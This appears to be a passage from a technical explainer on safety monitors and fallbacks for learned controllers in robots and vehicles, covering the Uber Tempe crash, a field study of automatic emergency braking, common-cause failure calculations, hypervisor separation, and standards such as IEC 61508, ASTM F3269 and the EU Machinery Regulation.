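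The car's other monitor was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at below 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model of car on a closed course using a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

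After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and to brake as hard as permitted even if braking could only reduce the impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

False alarms are a real problem, and Uber was right to take them seriously. From September 2016 until just before the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say why, but unexpected braking can cause such crashes.

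The warehouse monitor could also wait for confirmation. If false alarms occurred independently in 0.5% of checks, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce them from 180 an hour to about one every 220 hours. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 0.72 metres, so the engineers would have to add that distance to every threshold. A delay of one second, as in Uber's design, would add 3.6 metres. Confirmation also does little to prevent false alarms when a reflective jacket confuses the scanner for three seconds. As with the humanoid's stopping threshold, reducing false alarms leads to more misses unless the engineers improve the detection itself or give the robot more room.

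### Automatic emergency braking on public roads

Automatic emergency braking is a monitor for a system whose main controller is a human driver, and enough cars now have it to measure its effect. The largest recent study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It comes from PARTS, a partnership of US carmakers and the country's road safety regulator.

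The study has no record of how far each car was driven, so it uses crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a substitute. Braking systems should not affect these, and a car that is on the road more will be hit more often. Let $A$ be the number of crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead, and $B$ the number in which it was hit from behind. With the index 1 for cars with emergency braking and 0 for cars without it, the basic estimate is

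$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{A_1/B_1}{A_0/B_0}$$

PARTS also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. These are the estimated reductions:

| Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

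For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" includes only those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.

The first figure has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 48.5% to 49.7%. It improved from 45.5% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. The 8.5% for pedestrians and cyclists is far less certain, with an interval from 3.6% to 13.2%, and shows no statistically significant improvement in newer cars.

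Halving rear-end crashes is a remarkable result for a monitor that drivers can switch off. The field figure for pedestrians is a sobering 8.5%, compared with 85% in Volvo's simulation, where emergency braking avoided 17 of 20 collisions. The two aren't directly comparable, because the simulation covers one crash, one model of car and ideal sensors, whereas the field data include darkness, rain, older systems and systems that were switched off. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat a simulated coverage figure as a forecast.

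The study does not measure unneeded braking. Police reports cover crashes, and a car that brakes for a shadow on an empty road doesn't cause one. Unneeded braking may cause a rear-end crash if another car is close behind, but the study counts the braking car in $B$, the crashes it treats as unrelated to the system. This makes emergency braking look more effective than it is. If unneeded braking caused equipped cars to be hit from behind 5% more often, the true reduction would be 46.6% instead of 49.1%, and the additional crashes would not be counted against the system. PARTS cites earlier comparisons based on distance driven that support its choice of $B$, so the error is probably small. Measuring unneeded braking would require recordings of every intervention, with video and the distance driven.

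The study is good evidence that a monitor can work for years on ordinary cars driven by their owners, and it shows that coverage varies greatly with the kind of hazard. Its percentages don't apply to learned controllers, because they depend on the mistakes that human drivers make. A driver looking at a phone may run into a stationary car in plain view, which is easy for a radar to detect. A neural network doesn't get distracted, so it will rarely make that mistake. More of its remaining crashes may involve people who are hard for sensors to detect, so the figure for pedestrians may be more relevant.

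The method is also hard to repeat for driverless cars. PARTS could compare cars with and without emergency braking because carmakers sold both, and even then it needed a special correction for model years from 2020 on, when few cars lacked the system. No company should put driverless cars on the road without a monitor just to create a comparison group, so engineers will again have to use simulator replay to estimate what would have happened without each intervention.

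## Independence, standards and the safety case

Before the warehouse robot drives among people, its owner usually has to convince someone else, such as an insurer, a customer or a regulator, that it should. In many industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that no system is free of risk. "Acceptably safe" therefore means that the remaining risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below the level society tolerates.

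A safety case needs both test results and an argument that explains why they support the safety claim. For example, if the monitor has handled 2,995 dangerous encounters without a miss, the company also has to show that those encounters resemble the ones the robot will have in service.

### The argument for a monitored robot

The case for the robot with its neural network, monitor and brakes needs four claims:

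1. The engineers know the hazards.
2. The monitor detects every hazard in time.
3. The fallback action then prevents the harm.
4. The monitor and the fallback do not fail for the same reasons as the network.

A hazard analysis supports the claim that the engineers know the hazards, but it can't show that they have found them all. Cruise had prepared its cars for a side collision, but not for one that leaves a person under the car. According to the National Academies, the approach also depends on the system working in conditions similar to those its designers considered. If the warehouse opens a shop for visitors, children may run in the aisles, and an analysis that assumed only trained staff no longer applies. The safety case should therefore state the operating domain and name someone responsible for noticing when the robot is operating outside it.

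The proofs and tests behind the claim about detection hold only under certain conditions. The stopping distances assume that people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s and that the scanner has a clear view of them. The monitor's measured coverage applies only to the network that the engineers tested it with. If the safety case records these conditions next to each piece of evidence, the company can see what to redo after retraining the network.

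Brake tests support the claim about the fallback, as long as somebody repeats them. An emergency brake that the robot rarely uses can fail months before anyone notices. If hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$, and a test at intervals of $T$ finds and repairs them, the brake is out of order for this fraction of the time:

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The formula divides by 2 because, on average, a fault has existed for half the test interval when the test finds it. Suppose the brake develops a hidden fault once in 50 years. With one test a year, it would fail in 1 of 100 emergencies. If the robot tests its brakes every morning, that falls to 1 in 36,500. The monitor also needs regular tests, especially if the network is good, because the monitor may then go months without intervening.

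### Common causes

Engineers want the monitor and the network to fail independently because they can then multiply the failure rates. Suppose the network fails to slow down for a person in one of 1,000 encounters, and the monitor or the brakes it triggers fail in one of 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen in one of a million encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of these failures have a cause that disables both, such as dirt on a laser scanner that the network and the monitor share. Let $q$ be the failure probability of each channel and $\beta$ the share of its failures with a common cause. Then

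$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

The common causes contribute 0.00005 and the coincidences only 0.0000009. Together that is about one joint failure in 20,000 encounters, fifty times as many as with independent channels. The table gives the average number of encounters per joint failure:

| Failures with a common cause | Each channel fails once in 1,000 | Each channel fails once in 10,000 |
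|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 | 990,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 100,000 |

In the 5% row, making both channels ten times more reliable reduces joint failures tenfold instead of a hundredfold. A third channel that used the same scanner would hardly help, because the dirt would disable it too.

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. Its current edition (IEC, 2010) includes guidance on quantifying common-cause failures, but the method covers only those related to hardware. It therefore does not cover cases in which a learned controller and its monitor fail together while all the hardware works.

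Two channels can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, even without a shared component, because some encounters are hard for any sensor. Suppose one encounter in 100 is hard, say with a person in dark overalls half hidden by a rack. Each channel fails in a tenth of the hard encounters and never in the easy ones, so each fails once in 1,000 encounters overall. Even if the channels fail independently of each other within the hard encounters, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all encounters, or one in 10,000. Buying the second sensor from a different manufacturer wouldn't change this if both sensors have trouble with the same people.

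Testing can't easily establish independence either. To support the one-in-a-million figure, engineers would have to show that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of the encounters in which the network fails. This takes 2,995 network failures without a miss. At one failure per 1,000 encounters, that means about 3 million encounters, as many as a direct test of the joint rate would take. A simulator can produce network failures faster, but only from causes that somebody has modelled. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design, by listing what the channels share and asking what happens when each shared element fails.

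Some shared parts are harmless. A power cut stops both the network and the monitor, but the robot still comes to rest if springs then apply the brakes. A dirty scanner that shows an empty aisle is dangerous because both channels keep running on the same wrong information.

### Separation with a hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues use software to remove many of the common causes of failure without adding a second computer. They split one computer into two isolated virtual machines using a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, beneath the operating systems. The hypervisor gives each machine its own processor cores, memory and ports. The network's machine reads measurements from one buffer in shared memory and writes its proposed commands to another. The hypervisor also divides up the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, which limits how much a busy network can slow the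 monitor.

The first test machine was a rotary inverted pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and the controller has to keep a rod at the end of the arm upright. The monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when the index falls below 0.1. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the rod back towards balance.

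In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. The margin is very thin, although a late answer should only hand control to the fallback. A more serious gap for a safety case is that the monitor checks the present state instead of the predicted next one, which Nesti and colleagues explain is needed to guarantee stability. They left out the prediction because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is a sensible choice for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case would then rest on experimental results instead of a proof of stability.

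The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor course about 20 metres long. As an obstacle gets closer, the protected half of the computer limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person confirms that it may continue. Nesti and colleagues commanded the rover to drive at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attacker, the rover completed the course at a limited speed. They recorded no missed obstacles and no false alarms.

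The simulated attack used an input that the designers had built in for the purpose, so it tested the speed limits but not whether an attacker could break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors disclose that they hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

For the safety case, the main limitation is what the two halves still share. They run on the same chip, and the rover's network steers by the same three laser distances that the monitor uses. If the scanner reports an obstacle as further away than it is, the network may drive towards it and the monitor will let it. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. The warehouse robot would need different measures for different common causes:

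| Common cause | What could separate the network from the monitor |
|---|---|
| The network's software crashes or uses too much memory | a hypervisor |
| An attacker takes over the network's operating system | a hypervisor, unless the attacker also breaks that |
| The chip fails | a second computer |
| Dirt covers the laser scanner | a sensor of another type, such as radar |
| A rack hides the person | a sensor in another place, such as on the ceiling |
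| All the engineers assume that nobody runs | a review by people outside the team |

Added separation can also cause new problems. Uber, for example, switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because radar frequencies clashed.

### Rules for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as active, applies to aircraft, and drones in particular. It allows an unverified main controller if the monitor, the fallback, the switch between the controllers, and an input manager all reach the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

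The input manager deals with bad sensor data, which Simplex alone does not. It has to check measurements against each other and against known models of behaviour, and report the measurements' accuracy and delay. If the warehouse robot's wheel sensor reads 2 m/s but the measured distance to the end of the aisle stays the same, at least one sensor is wrong. This check could uncover some of the common causes in the table above.

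Designers also have to calculate where the arrangement works. If $D_{F_i}$ contains the operating points at which they can vouch for fallback $i$, and $D_{M_j}$ those at which they can vouch for detection by monitor $j$, the covered region is

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{F_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

and the aircraft may use the arrangement only inside $D$. This is a useful discipline, but the formula is coarse. Taken literally, a monitor for excessive speed would cover an operating point at which nothing could detect a wrong turn.

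The ASTM practice separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, detect failures of the four components, and have the fallback's command ready when the monitor selects it. Partitioning, an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against frequent switching are only recommendations. The practice has no separate requirement on common causes of failure, so designers have to cover them in the aircraft's general safety assessment.

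The 2021 edition also lets companies upgrade the main controller after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This is reasonable for a proof about the fallback, but companies would still have to measure the monitor's coverage again.

### Integrity levels and learned software

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function, such as stopping a robot before it reaches a person, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and electronic flight controls as one of SIL 4. Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, the level also affects how rigorously a company has to meet the standard's other requirements.

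The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new hardware part introduces requirements on common-cause failures. The new software part adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and puts the guidance on data-driven systems in a separate annex.

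The new edition gives little guidance on how to make a neural network safe. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, refers to three classes of AI software. Engineers can develop class I with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. The draft covers class I directly, but covers class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still in preparation. The third part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

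A deep network that steers from camera images probably belongs in class II or III. This gives a company a strong reason to keep the network out of the safety function and use a conventional monitor and brakes instead.

The new edition of IEC 61508 also sets levels of independence for the people who check the safety work. IEC 62061, the corresponding standard for machine control systems, has similar requirements for software verification and validation in its latest consolidated edition (IEC, 2026). If the engineers who trained the network also write the monitor's tests, they may leave the same situations out of the training data and the tests.

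### Vehicles, robots and EU law

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508, for faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault. The National Academies describe these as situations that exceed what a working system can do, or foreseeable misuse. Such hazards can arise when a network wasn't trained on examples of people pushing bicycles across a road, or when a rack blocks a monitor's scanner.

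UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address. The standard prescribes no technology and sets no minimum for performance on the road. It calls for companies to track indicators during operation that would show when a claim in the safety case has become false. For the warehouse robot, a suitable indicator would be the number of people each month whom the scanner first detects at less than 3.62 metres, the distance the robot needs to stop.

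The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 governs industrial robot arms, and its binding annex on separation distances affects how their monitors calculate thresholds. Mobile robots have separate standards, and in the United States the Association for Advancing Automation completed a three-part series for them in September 2026. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), the last part sets out what companies using the robots must do in daily operation. These duties matter for the safety case because only the company running the warehouse can keep the floor dry and the scanner clean.

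The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding law, and its corrected text applies from 20 January 2027. An autonomous machine's control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, a limit that a monitor can enforce. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A monitor that keeps learning would need this assessment, but a learning main controller may not if a conventional monitor performs the safety function. It is less clear how the wording applies to a monitor whose network stays fixed after delivery.

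### Does recognising 99% of unsafe states meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues write that their stopping monitor for a humanoid can meet SIL 2 because, at a strict threshold, it detects more than 99% of unsafe states. SIL 2 is a meaningful target for a robot because the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required it or an equivalent rating by default, along with hardware that tolerates one fault.

The monitor recognised 99.38% of unsafe states in simulation and missed 0.62%. That miss rate falls within the IEC 61508 range for SIL 2, which Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* gives as a failure probability of at least 0.1% and less than 1%.

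In this experiment, a state counted as unsafe if the simulated stop had failed from there. If the monitor recognises such a state and triggers the stop, the robot probably falls or hits something, as it did in the simulation. The safety function works only if the monitor triggers the stop earlier, while the robot can still complete it. Sun and colleagues didn't measure how often the monitor does this.

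Even if recognition did prevent the accident, SIL 2 applies to the whole safety function, from the sensors to the stop. That function may fail in at most 1% of emergencies. The monitor misses 0.62%, so the sensors, computer, switch and fallback together can fail in no more than about 0.4%.

The range of 0.1% to 1% also applies only to functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as a relief system in a chemical plant. Green Hills Software's table puts the figures under a "per hour" heading, which makes them easy to misread. For functions that have to act more often, the SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. The humanoid got into states from which it couldn't stop safely during its normal work of picking up and putting down objects. If the monitor had to act only once an hour and missed 0.62% of the time, it would fail more than 6,000 times as often as the limit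 allows.

The result also comes from the most favourable test. Converted to the standard's ranges for rare emergencies, which are the more lenient ones, the results look like this:

| Test | Unsafe states missed | Reduction in risk | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strict threshold | 0.62% | 161-fold | SIL 2 |
| Recordings from the real robot | 5.9% | 17-fold | SIL 1 |
| Simulation, high floor friction | 25.3% | 4-fold | none |

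A stricter threshold would improve the results in the second and third rows, but the monitor already rejected 30% of the safe states in the real robot's recordings, and it rejected 38% at the strict threshold in the first row.

A recognition rate alone cannot establish SIL 2, because the standard also covers how a company specifies, writes and tests the software, and how the hardware behaves when part of it fails. A poster by PR electronics, an instrument maker, summarises two routes to hardware compliance. Under the first, a single microprocessor-based channel qualifies for SIL 2 only if at least 90% of its failures are safe or detected. Under the second, a SIL 2 function that has to act often must keep working after one hardware fault. Sun and colleagues present no evidence of hardware compliance by either route, or of a development process that meets the standard.

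Their claim therefore doesn't hold, but the monitor could still be useful in a safety case that doesn't rely on it. A certified laser scanner could slow the humanoid and bring it to a standing posture while a person is still well out of its reach, and the SIL 2 claim would depend on that function. The learned monitor would then mainly reduce how often the robot falls over in an empty area.
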